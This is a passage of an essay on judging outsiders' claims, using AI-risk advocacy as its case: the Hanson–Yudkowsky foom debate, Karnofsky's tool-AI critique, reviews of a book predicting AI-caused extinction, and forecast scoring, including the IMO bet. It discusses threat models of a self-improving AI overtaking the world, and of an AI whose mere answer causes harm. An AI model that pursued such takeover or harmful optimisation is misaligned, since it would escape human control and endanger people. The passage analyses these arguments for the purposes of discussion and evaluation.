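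Much of the increase has little to do with crankery. In an article by Gault (2026), arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", researchers who split one study into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors for much of the low-quality work. Supposed breakthroughs by outsiders add to the problem, because a person with a theory of everything can now have an AI system turn it into a plausible manuscript. We can't tell from the arXiv totals how many people do this, since many of them would never get past endorsement.

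As style has become less reliable, arXiv has come to rely more on established researchers. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, which The Decoder describes as an external quality gate. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, because a university email address is no longer enough. These are understandable ways to protect volunteer moderators, but they make it harder for a pioneer on a neglected question to post work. A position paper is a natural way to argue that such a question deserves study, and it may be hard to find referees or an endorser for a subject nobody works on.

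Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that arXiv is letting volunteers' free time determine how much science enters the record. Someone who uses AI to run analyses overnight may produce good results faster than before, so high output isn't proof of low quality. Avasthi's own post illustrates why readers can learn little about an author from AI-written prose. Avasthi says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, organized the first draft from a list of grievances and ideas, and that Avasthi then argued with it and revised whatever seemed wrong. A careless person could have published the first draft, and it might have looked just as good.

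Checking the references is one surface test that still works, because it shows how carefully the author worked. A reader who has never studied the subject can look up ten references and see whether they exist and support the sentences that cite them. If several don't, the author probably didn't check the work. Authors who submit a paper with invented references, or with an AI system's instructions still in the text, now risk a year's suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). Accurate references are weaker evidence that an author isn't a crank, because cranks can check their references too.

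AI has also given outsiders a way to show they are right, regardless of how they seem. Some amateurs now use it to obtain correct mathematical results, with proofs checked by a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Such an amateur would get no credit for refereed papers on Caldwell's index and might get points for boasting on Baez's, but the proof would be correct anyway. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the amateur claims to have solved. A proof assistant can't check a forecast that advanced AI will end in catastrophe, because the forecast depends on assumptions about the world that a proof can't establish.

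## Checking how the outsider deals with critics

Cranks don't change their minds in response to competent criticism, so the most direct way to tell whether someone is a crank is to read their exchanges with competent critics. Such critics are scarce when no field owns the question, so whether the outsider looked for them is also evidence.

### What counts as engagement

An outsider who wants to find their own mistakes seeks out the people most likely to spot them, not just friendly readers or weak opponents. They also restate a critic's view accurately enough that the critic accepts it. The outsider's supporters can't judge this, because a caricature often looks accurate to people who already reject the view. The outsider then has to answer the strongest objection. A judge with little time can ask the critic which objection that is and read only the answer to it.

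It also matters whether the outsider ever concedes a point when doing so could lose them money or support. It is much harder to tell donors that a critic is right about how you ran your organization, or to give up an argument that won you supporters, than to say "I may be wrong." People who are right about the main question have no reason to change their position on it, so holding firm is not a bad sign in itself. But hardly anyone gets every detail right over years of argument with capable people, so someone who has never conceded anything probably isn't listening.

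A long reply doesn't show that the outsider has dealt with the criticism. Cranks often have more time to argue than their critics do, and a very long reply can make it hard to notice that it leaves out the main objection.

### Replies that turn every criticism into support

An *immunizing strategy* is a way of replying that turns any criticism into support for the theory. Critics of Freud often give the example of an analyst who tells a patient that he secretly hates his father. The analyst counts both agreement and angry denial as confirmation of the theory, because he takes the denial as a sign that the patient is repressing the truth.

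A patient's agreement and denial can't both be evidence for the theory. Suppose a listener gives the theory a 20 percent chance of being right and thinks the patient is equally likely to agree or deny. If a denial would raise that chance to 30 percent, agreement must lower it to 10 percent, because the two must average 20 percent. Someone judging an outsider can therefore ask, before the critics respond, which reaction from them would count against the outsider's theory.

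A milder version blames disagreement on the critics' defects. Karnofsky (2012) complained that the Singularity Institute often seemed to attribute people's rejection of its arguments to their "inferior general rationality." Bad reasoning is sometimes why people reject good arguments, but this explanation fits every rejection equally well, and anyone who relies on it has little reason to improve the argument.

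In a December 2008 post included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky lists three ways to justify a lasting disagreement with someone: their arguments are clearly flawed, they clearly haven't taken your arguments into account, or they clearly trust their own judgment too much. He points out that creationists say all three about scientists, and suggests not relying on any of them unless it would be obvious to an onlooker.

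### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky. In late 2008 they argued there about whether AI would "foom," meaning a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world before anyone could stop it. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed the argument.

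Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that one AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson put below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent.

Hanson argued from economic history. World growth had sped up greatly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each time the gains had spread more widely than before. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's head start seemed the most likely to lead to runaway improvement, but he lost most of his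 funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from many people. Even twenty brilliant insights, each making a system twice as effective, would make it only about a million times as effective, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky thought economic history was the wrong guide, because all the workers in it had human brains. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, yet only humans built a civilization. Transistors are also more than a million times as fast as neurons. An AI that could redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next. He thought this might take a week, but said two years would be fast enough for his argument.

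Hanson replied that visible flaws in the brain show that it could be improved, but not that anyone could improve it quickly. You can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. He later added that humans had overtaken chimpanzees by using language to accumulate knowledge, which did not require a vastly better brain design.

Yudkowsky does well at seeking out a capable critic. When he and Hanson debated again at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, he called Hanson by far the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion, with no obvious second. MIRI then published the whole debate as a book of more than 700 pages, including Hanson's point-by-point answers to six of Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was not trying to hide the objections.

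Both men had trouble restating the other's view. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had misreported his guess about how fast a future economy would grow, and Yudkowsky said he would correct the text. Hanson described Yudkowsky as predicting growth of twenty orders of magnitude within about a week, and Yudkowsky answered that he expected the early stages to take years. In 2012, after four years and two debates, Yudkowsky was still writing that Hanson had "one true analogy," to the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied that this did not describe his position well, because he was using those revolutions as weak evidence and mainly arguing that people should reason with concepts that growth researchers had already tested.

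Neither man moved much on the main question. The audience at Jane Street started out 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favor and ended 33 to 32 in Hanson's, so the clearest effect was that twenty fewer people took a side. Hanson said the result probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates. He had conceded at the start that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody should work on the possibility, and that Yudkowsky seemed a good candidate. That concession from the idea's most capable critic would have been enough for a judge who wanted to know only whether the question deserved study.

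Hanson later became more doubtful about the timing, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson's current estimate of AI doom below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99 percent. Those figures cover any AI catastrophe, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2008 estimates, but the two men have clearly not converged. Liron Shapira, who debated Hanson in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, thinks Yudkowsky has given up on debating Hanson again.

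One later remark by Yudkowsky is harder to classify. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, improving as fast as it did. He then said he lost because reality was more extreme than he was on the "Yudkowsky-Hanson spectrum," so his mistake counted against Hanson. He would have won the bet if AlphaGo had improved slowly, but he took its fast improvement as support for his side of the debate.

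This may not be an immunizing strategy, though it looks like one. If someone expects fast progress and it turns out even faster, their mistake was not taking their own theory far enough. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that the gains had come without the self-improvement he had emphasized in 2008. But Hanson mainly doubted that a single project could get ahead of the rest of the world, and fast progress at one game is little evidence about that. To rule out immunizing, a judge would need to know what Yudkowsky would have said about the debate if progress had been slow.

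### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He had read most of its public writing and talked at length with its supporters. GiveWell (2011) published his exchange that year with one of them, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He also showed a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both wrote long replies that summer.

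| Karnofsky's objection | The reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Even if a hundred leading experts had checked a "Friendly" AI, turning it on would probably end in disaster | Yudkowsky: the problem is very hard but finite, so how can Karnofsky know that all the experts would miss something? | Disputed |
| The institute ignores the difference between tools and agents | Yudkowsky: tools have hidden dangers too, and making them safe takes the same expertise | Disputed, though Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had published no clear answer |
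| Its scenario depends on many specific assumptions, so its theory will probably prove irrelevant | Muehlhauser: the case does not require a sudden takeoff, and researchers would adapt to whatever kind of AI seemed likely | Disputed |
| It lacks impressive endorsements | Muehlhauser: generally true, but it hadn't tried very hard to get them | Conceded |
| It avoids tests of its own ability | Muehlhauser: such tests matter, but developing commercial products would be a distraction | Partly conceded |
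| Its staff believe they are unusually rational, without good evidence | Muehlhauser: they are more rational than most people, but have often overestimated themselves | Partly conceded |
| It spends most of its time on things other than AI research | Muehlhauser: it first needed money and supporters to form a research team | Disputed |
| In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 percent of that year's budget | Muehlhauser: the concern is right, and several people now check the accounts | Conceded |

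Muehlhauser's concessions were risky, because he made them on a site where many of the institute's donors would read them. After seeing the draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favor. Muehlhauser also wrote that its leaders had often been quite irrational about running an organization. When he became director and phoned its advisors, most of them said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

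The institute did change. It adopted a strategic plan, published monthly progress reports, consolidated its bank accounts, and moved its rationality training to a separate organization. By October 2013, when Karnofsky questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser for Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), it was running research workshops and trying to attract technical people to them. But the critique did not cause all of these changes. Some date from 2009, and others began when Muehlhauser and a new development director arrived in September 2011. Karnofsky himself had noticed the better leadership. It is also a good sign that the institute was already fixing problems when he pointed them out.

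The argument about tools and agents went less well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually separate working out a plan from carrying it out, so even a very powerful AI could remain a tool that only displayed its plans. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and helpful critique, then argued that displaying a plan safely is harder than it sounds. He borrowed a reader's example of someone who asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will soon die and that nothing can be done. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The AI caused the death just by answering. Yudkowsky added that people might be unable to check a sufficiently clever plan, and that much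 software already acts without human approval, such as programs that adjust a car's fuel mix or trade shares within microseconds.

This answers the claim that a tool would obviously be safe, but Karnofsky had claimed only that it would be safer than an agent. Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent, writing that many experts had proposed solutions to the problem and hardly any had proposed tools. That is a fair defense against the charge of missing something obvious, but a weaker excuse for failing to discuss an idea that Karnofsky had raised with Tallinn a year earlier.

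The two continued in the comments. Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He suggested having it print its plan and answer questions about the consequences, but giving it no power to act. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, so nobody knows how to give it a goal in the outside world or how to read its plans. He apologized that his reply felt uncooperative. Karnofsky then summarized the two difficulties in his own words and argued that software developers routinely overcome similar ones. Yudkowsky answered that building AI differs from ordinary programming, and complained about "reference class tennis," in which each side keeps returning to its favorite comparison.

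Karnofsky and Yudkowsky didn't agree, but they narrowed the dispute. Karnofsky finished by listing three remaining differences and asking for examples of real software that people could not have developed safely as a tool. Yudkowsky wanted to keep parts of an AI understandable to its programmers, and he volunteered that his plans might fail there. Cranks seldom tell a critic where their own plan is most likely to fail. Karnofsky later gave up the tool objection, though mainly because of what he learned elsewhere.

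The exchange also shows how little length matters. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. One reader condensed Yudkowsky's essay into a short list of points, which Yudkowsky said looked pretty good. Someone then asked whether the essay was ten times too long.

### Arguing on one's own forum

Both exchanges took place mostly on blogs where the institute's supporters gathered, and an argument can seem stronger than it is when most of its readers already accept its premises. Karnofsky published his critique only on Less Wrong, the institute's discussion site, because he thought everyone who cared would see it there. He complained that the institute put little effort into engaging people who disagreed with it and published few papers for the size of its staff, while its core staff spent much of their time on blog posts.

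The institute's defenders replied that few academics would engage. This reply had some merit. In 2012, Yudkowsky could reasonably call a detailed critique rare, and Karnofsky himself later decided that AI experts had mostly not engaged with the institute's ideas. Muehlhauser added that turning hundreds of informal arguments into clear papers took more money and staff than the institute had.

However, the reply doesn't excuse neglecting what academics had already written, since anyone can read economics papers without an economist's cooperation. Hanson told Yudkowsky that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth. Yudkowsky said he would not necessarily trust them on this question, because all their experience was with humans. He may have been right, but his case would have been stronger if he had first shown where their models failed.

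Yudkowsky was more careful about choosing a referee. When Hanson suggested asking Garrett Jones, a colleague who studied intelligence and growth, Yudkowsky was interested but wanted to know whether Hanson had already discussed the dispute with Jones. He applied the same standard to himself when he didn't count the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, who shared one of his views, as an independent witness because the two had talked too much.

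Writing mainly for insiders also makes it harder for outsiders to object. Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises of the case for AI danger he denied, which was a sensible way to find their disagreement. Caplan (2016) answered point by point. On the first premise, he agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but said the rest of that premise was so full of jargon that he couldn't tell whether he agreed.

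Academics eventually examined the idea more closely. The philosopher David Thorstad published *Against the singularity hypothesis* in *Philosophical Studies*, and Harris summarized it for a forum where many readers worry about AI. Before that, Hanson had complained in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that almost nobody was still evaluating how likely a foom was, and that even Bostrom's book basically assumed it. If Hanson was right, the people who warned about AI had become less willing to argue about this premise as more people were accepting their conclusion.

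### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book making their case to the general public. It argues that a superhuman AI developed with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop anyone from building one. Some reviewers praised its clarity and urgency. Others dismissed it, including Jacob Aron in *New Scientist*, who thought the arguments were appealing on the surface but fatally flawed.

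The most useful critics for a judge were people who already took AI risk seriously, because they knew the arguments and weren't inclined to dismiss them. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that MIRI's older case had relied heavily on an AI rapidly improving itself, while the book hardly defended that idea. The book's argument still seemed to depend on a sharp break between AI systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to stop. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection. He also doubted the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution, because developers can try to inspect the minds they are producing and plan how those minds develop, which evolution could not do.

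Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff. He argued that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first time that an AI is able to overpower humanity, and nobody can learn from a mistake made then. This reply addresses the strongest objection. Muehlhauser had already told Karnofsky in 2012 that the case didn't require a sudden takeoff, so Harms wasn't making up a new excuse.

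Still, it doesn't answer the whole objection. Gradual progress would give researchers more practice before that first critical test, so it should make disaster somewhat less likely. If expecting a fast takeoff once made the authors more confident of catastrophe, relying on it less should make them less confident, unless they now have another reason, and a reader can reasonably ask what it is. A conclusion starts to look immunized against criticism when its proponents stay equally certain of it whichever supporting argument is removed.

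The authors also answer common objections online, chapter by chapter. This is helpful, but it is weaker evidence of engagement than replying to a named critic, because the authors word each objection themselves and don't need a critic to accept the wording. Yudkowsky has also argued with named opponents. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports on an online debate between him and Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had all been prominent with him on the Extropians mailing list decades earlier.

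According to the same article, Yudkowsky was once enthusiastic about superintelligence and then radically changed his mind. That meant giving up a lot, since he had founded an organization to build the technology he came to fear. The change is good evidence that he could abandon a cherished plan in the early 2000s, but weaker evidence of how he treats critics now, because it happened long before the book and moved him toward the view he has defended ever since.

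## Checking for claims that can be scored, and scoring them

How outsiders answer their critics shows how serious they are but not who was right, which a dated forecast can help establish. If someone predicted in 1999 that a technology would exist by 2010, anyone can now check whether it did, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind the prediction.

### What makes a number useful

A forecast is most useful if it includes all of the following:

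- a number, such as a probability or a quantity
- a date
- a condition that settles whether it came true, clear enough that opponents would agree on the result
- a derivation that other people can alter, so that someone who disputes an assumption can change it and see how far the answer moves

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) has a good derivation. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024. A reader who thinks the brain is 1,000 times as powerful as the higher figure can redo the calculation. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which at 18 months each would delay the latest date by 15 years, to about 2039. A reader who rejects the whole approach, because fast hardware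 is no use without the right software, can still see what they are rejecting.

Suppose a man announces that, according to a formula he spent twenty years perfecting, civilization has a "collapse coefficient" of 0.8734. The four decimal places make the number look scientific, but he gives no date and doesn't say what would count as a collapse, so nothing that happens could show that 0.8734 is more accurate than 0.2. If someone asks where the number comes from, he recites the formula without explaining why its constants have the values they do or stating any assumptions that others could correct.

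Some cranks do give a date, but a date is helpful only if the forecaster accepts the result. The radio preacher Harold Camping calculated from the Bible that Judgment Day would come on May 21, 2011. When nothing visible happened, he said that the judgment had been spiritual and that the world would end in October. He admitted the next year that he had been wrong.

### Keeping score

The *logarithmic score* depends on how much probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

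score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year. If it passes, the forecaster scores log₂ 0.8, or −0.32. If it fails, the score is log₂ 0.2, or −2.32. Someone who said 50 percent scores −1 either way. The best possible score is zero, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

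Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they think. If they believe the chance is 70 percent, they can expect to average −0.88 by saying so, but −1.10 by exaggerating to 90 percent.

The score is in bits. A one-bit lead means the winner gave the outcome twice as much probability as the loser did, a likelihood ratio of 2. A judge who trusted the two theories equally before should now favor the winner's by 2 to 1, if the forecasts followed from the theories. Often they don't, or the winner was lucky, so it takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

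Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score instead, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that tournament questions are much tidier than real-life problems. This is especially a problem for unowned questions, where the parts that are easy to score may not be the ones that matter.

### Why extinction can't be scored in time

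If someone gives a 90 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040 and people are still alive then, the forecaster scores −3.32. The forecast can't be scored before 2040, and if everyone dies, no one will be left to score it. People who predict extinction can therefore be proved wrong, but no one will ever be able to confirm that they were right and that the people who dismissed it were wrong.

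A bet can get around this, but not very well. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he gets to spend the $100 and never has to repay it. But repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone who just wanted a loan might accept those terms, so the bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes.

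The alternative is to score predictions about earlier events. The outsider and the critics must disagree on these predictions, and such disagreements can be hard to find. Yudkowsky tried to find one with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, reports that they looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would be settled "before the end of days," but found no clean disagreement. They considered whether the world economy would double in some four-year period before the world ended, which Christiano thought more likely than Yudkowsky did. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but he noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was already close.

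A theory like this may still be true, since some disasters give little warning. But if it makes the same predictions as its rivals until the disaster, earlier events can't give other people a reason to share the forecaster's confidence.

### Garfinkel's list

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not give this estimate more weight than the estimates of other smart people who had thought about the subject for a long time. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, took the danger seriously and put the risk of such a catastrophe this century at a few percent. He supported his argument with a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions:

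- **Nanotechnology by 2010.** In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010." He was virtually certain that people would misuse them and thought humanity would probably die out unless superintelligence came first.
- **His own team's AI.** In 2001 he expected the Singularity Institute's AI to surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." The institute was also developing a programming language, Flare, and claimed that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In Garfinkel's view, the technical work from these years has had little clear use.
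- **A small team with little computing power.** In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement," a handful of programmers whose insights would let them write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Progress since then had depended on huge amounts of data and computing power.

Garfinkel calls the first two fairly clear-cut and the last one disputable, since events had not yet settled it. He adds that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, although his arguments still had important gaps and depended heavily on a sudden takeoff. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky later relied too much on a mathematical theorem about rational choice, which may imply very little about how AI systems will behave. As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failed forecasts into account. He had disowned everything he wrote before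 2003, but mainly because he had underestimated how hard it would be to make AI safe.

Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked." He chose them to show a tendency toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and says that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He defends the selection by pointing out that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel had not fully read some of the older works and thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

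Nobody can work out a success rate from such a list, any more than from a list of vindicated outsiders. The list does show that Yudkowsky had serious misses, but we can't give them a logarithmic score because he rarely attached probabilities to his predictions. If he was 60 percent confident about nanotechnology, the penalty for that miss would be 1.3 bits, compared with 4.3 bits if he was 95 percent confident.

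Yudkowsky's age partly excuses the 1999 forecast, but Garfinkel thinks it is still informative because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that a new technology would soon bring doom.

### Whether a mixed record is the price of early work

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most forceful reply in the comments. He agreed that people relied too much on Yudkowsky's views and that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but called him one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. Ngo wrote that in new areas "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He argued that most other researchers had cleaner records because they had never made big claims, often because they hadn't come up with the early ideas themselves.

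Ngo also pointed out that some people say what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust their view toward what everyone else thinks. The adjusted forecasts usually score better. But if people trust only those who adjust, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the people who supply new ideas lose influence.

Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but he answered that whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. In 2022 most people in that discussion already agreed that the danger was worth taking seriously. They mainly needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 percent or 99 percent, and originality doesn't help much with that.

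Ngo doubted that the exact number mattered so often. Suppose a funder is considering a project that will be useful only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives them a 90 percent chance and Ngo gives them 10 percent. The funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and then give it 30 percent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

That is only about twice Ngo's own estimate, and estimates of what a research grant will achieve are often much further off than that.

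Another commenter gave an example in which someone choosing between work on pandemics and work on AI would make a huge mistake by adopting the wrong figure for the chance that AI kills everyone. If that chance is 99.99 percent, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity makes a lasting difference in only 1 in 10,000 possible futures, compared with half of them if the chance is 50 percent.

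Ngo is right that a spotless record may mean only that someone never risked anything. But calling failures the "price of entry" could excuse any number of them, and a crank could say the same. How much a failure should count against a pioneer depends on how confident they were. Under a logarithmic score, someone who gives a startling idea a 20 percent chance loses 0.3 bits if it fails, while someone who gives it 90 percent loses 3.3. A pioneer who is honest about the odds can therefore propose many strange ideas and lose little on each one that fails. Yudkowsky's misses are weak evidence against reading him and stronger evidence against adopting his probabilities.

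### What other early advocates and their rivals predicted

Other people who warned about AI early made more cautious forecasts. Bostrom's 1998 paper set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but he put the chance by 2033 below 50 percent. His forecast isn't due yet, and he would lose less than one bit if 2033 passed without superhuman AI.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, said for years that he expected roughly human-level AI around 2025. On his blog he gave a probability distribution that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, and he left it unchanged at the end of 2011. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, and named AI as his number one risk for the century. He didn't claim to know how likely it was to cause extinction, and said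 the chance might be 5 percent or 50 percent.

The 2018 date passed without human-level AI, so Legg's score for that forecast is log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15 bits. His main forecast is still open, and it looks far more reasonable now than it did to most people in 2011.

Mainstream researchers expected a longer wait. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asking when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Across all groups, the median date was 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2040 for a 50 percent chance. Among those of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who replied, the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2050. The all-group forecast also lost about 0.15 bits when 2022 passed, so the dates that have passed don't yet show which side forecast better.

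Hanson was more skeptical than any of these groups. In 2012 he reported asking about a dozen AI researchers how far their own specialties had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 5 to 10 percent. At a steady pace, that implies a wait of two to four centuries. His derivation is easy to alter, and its assumption of a steady pace has held up worst.

Later surveys moved toward Legg's dates, but slowly at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) finds that machine-learning researchers barely changed their forecasts of human-level AI between 2016 and 2019, although they moved some nearer milestones forward. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar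 survey the year before. This revision means that recent progress surprised the people making the forecasts, but it doesn't show whether Legg's dates are right.

Forecasts in short-term contests can be scored against actual outcomes. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran such contests from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on several tests of AI ability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell at the far optimistic end of what both groups had thought possible. The AI experts had adjusted by the second year, but the superforecasters were still too pessimistic.

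A larger study gave much the same result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains.

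The early advocates' failed dates were mostly too soon, while their rivals' short-term forecasts mostly underestimated progress. This gives the advocates some credit, but less than it may seem, because someone who always says "sooner" will do well whenever progress is fast, just as someone who always expects share prices to rise will seem skilled in a boom. Yudkowsky in 2001 and Legg in 2011 both said "sooner," but only Legg's dates still look good.

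### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did eventually find one disagreement that events could settle. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six very hard problems, worth 42 points in total. In late 2021 the two men discussed whether an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8 percent, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16. Christiano posted the terms in February 2022. They were competing for credit, which Christiano worked out with the logarithmic score:

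| Result | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches gold | 0.08 | 0.16 | Yudkowsky, by log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit |
| No AI reaches gold | 0.92 | 0.84 | Christiano, by log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits |

Christiano also gave an AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads, and he wrote down in advance how losing would change his forecasts. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Writing this down made it harder for him to explain the result away.

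In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced AI systems that had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. Olympiad graders had marked Google's solutions. OpenAI had former medalists grade its own and published the proofs. A participant, apparently Christiano, commented on a prediction market on the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that he would concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had reached a gold-medal score. The market resolved in favor of gold, and according to a comment on the bet, Christiano confirmed the result.

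Yudkowsky therefore won one bit, but Christiano's more confident forecast held up, because neither system solved problem 6, the hardest. Christiano had also warned that a gold medal would depend partly on whether one of the four contests happened to have easy problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that roughly this happened, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

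Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who gave it 30 percent in 2022 scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky, and another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have put it above 16 percent. Christiano was uneasy that Yudkowsky's position might be the less unusual of the two in the field.

Yudkowsky did better against professional forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a 2.3 percent chance and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. Yudkowsky's 16 percent scores about 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters and 0.9 bits better than the experts. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a running public forecast whose median date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. It also quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's system. In 2021, as Steinhardt's student, Wei predicted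 that AI would score 30 percent on the MATH test by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The early advocates didn't all agree with Yudkowsky. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, bet against an AI gold medal in 2023, according to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. So belonging to the group that worried about AI did not guarantee being right about the Olympiad.

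After the result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said it was still entirely unclear whether machines would get from high-school techniques to helping with modern research. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow (mentioned in passing in *gw's Shortform*, 2026). Buzzard gave no probability, so his remark can't be scored, but anyone who took it as a reason to expect a long wait was mistaken.

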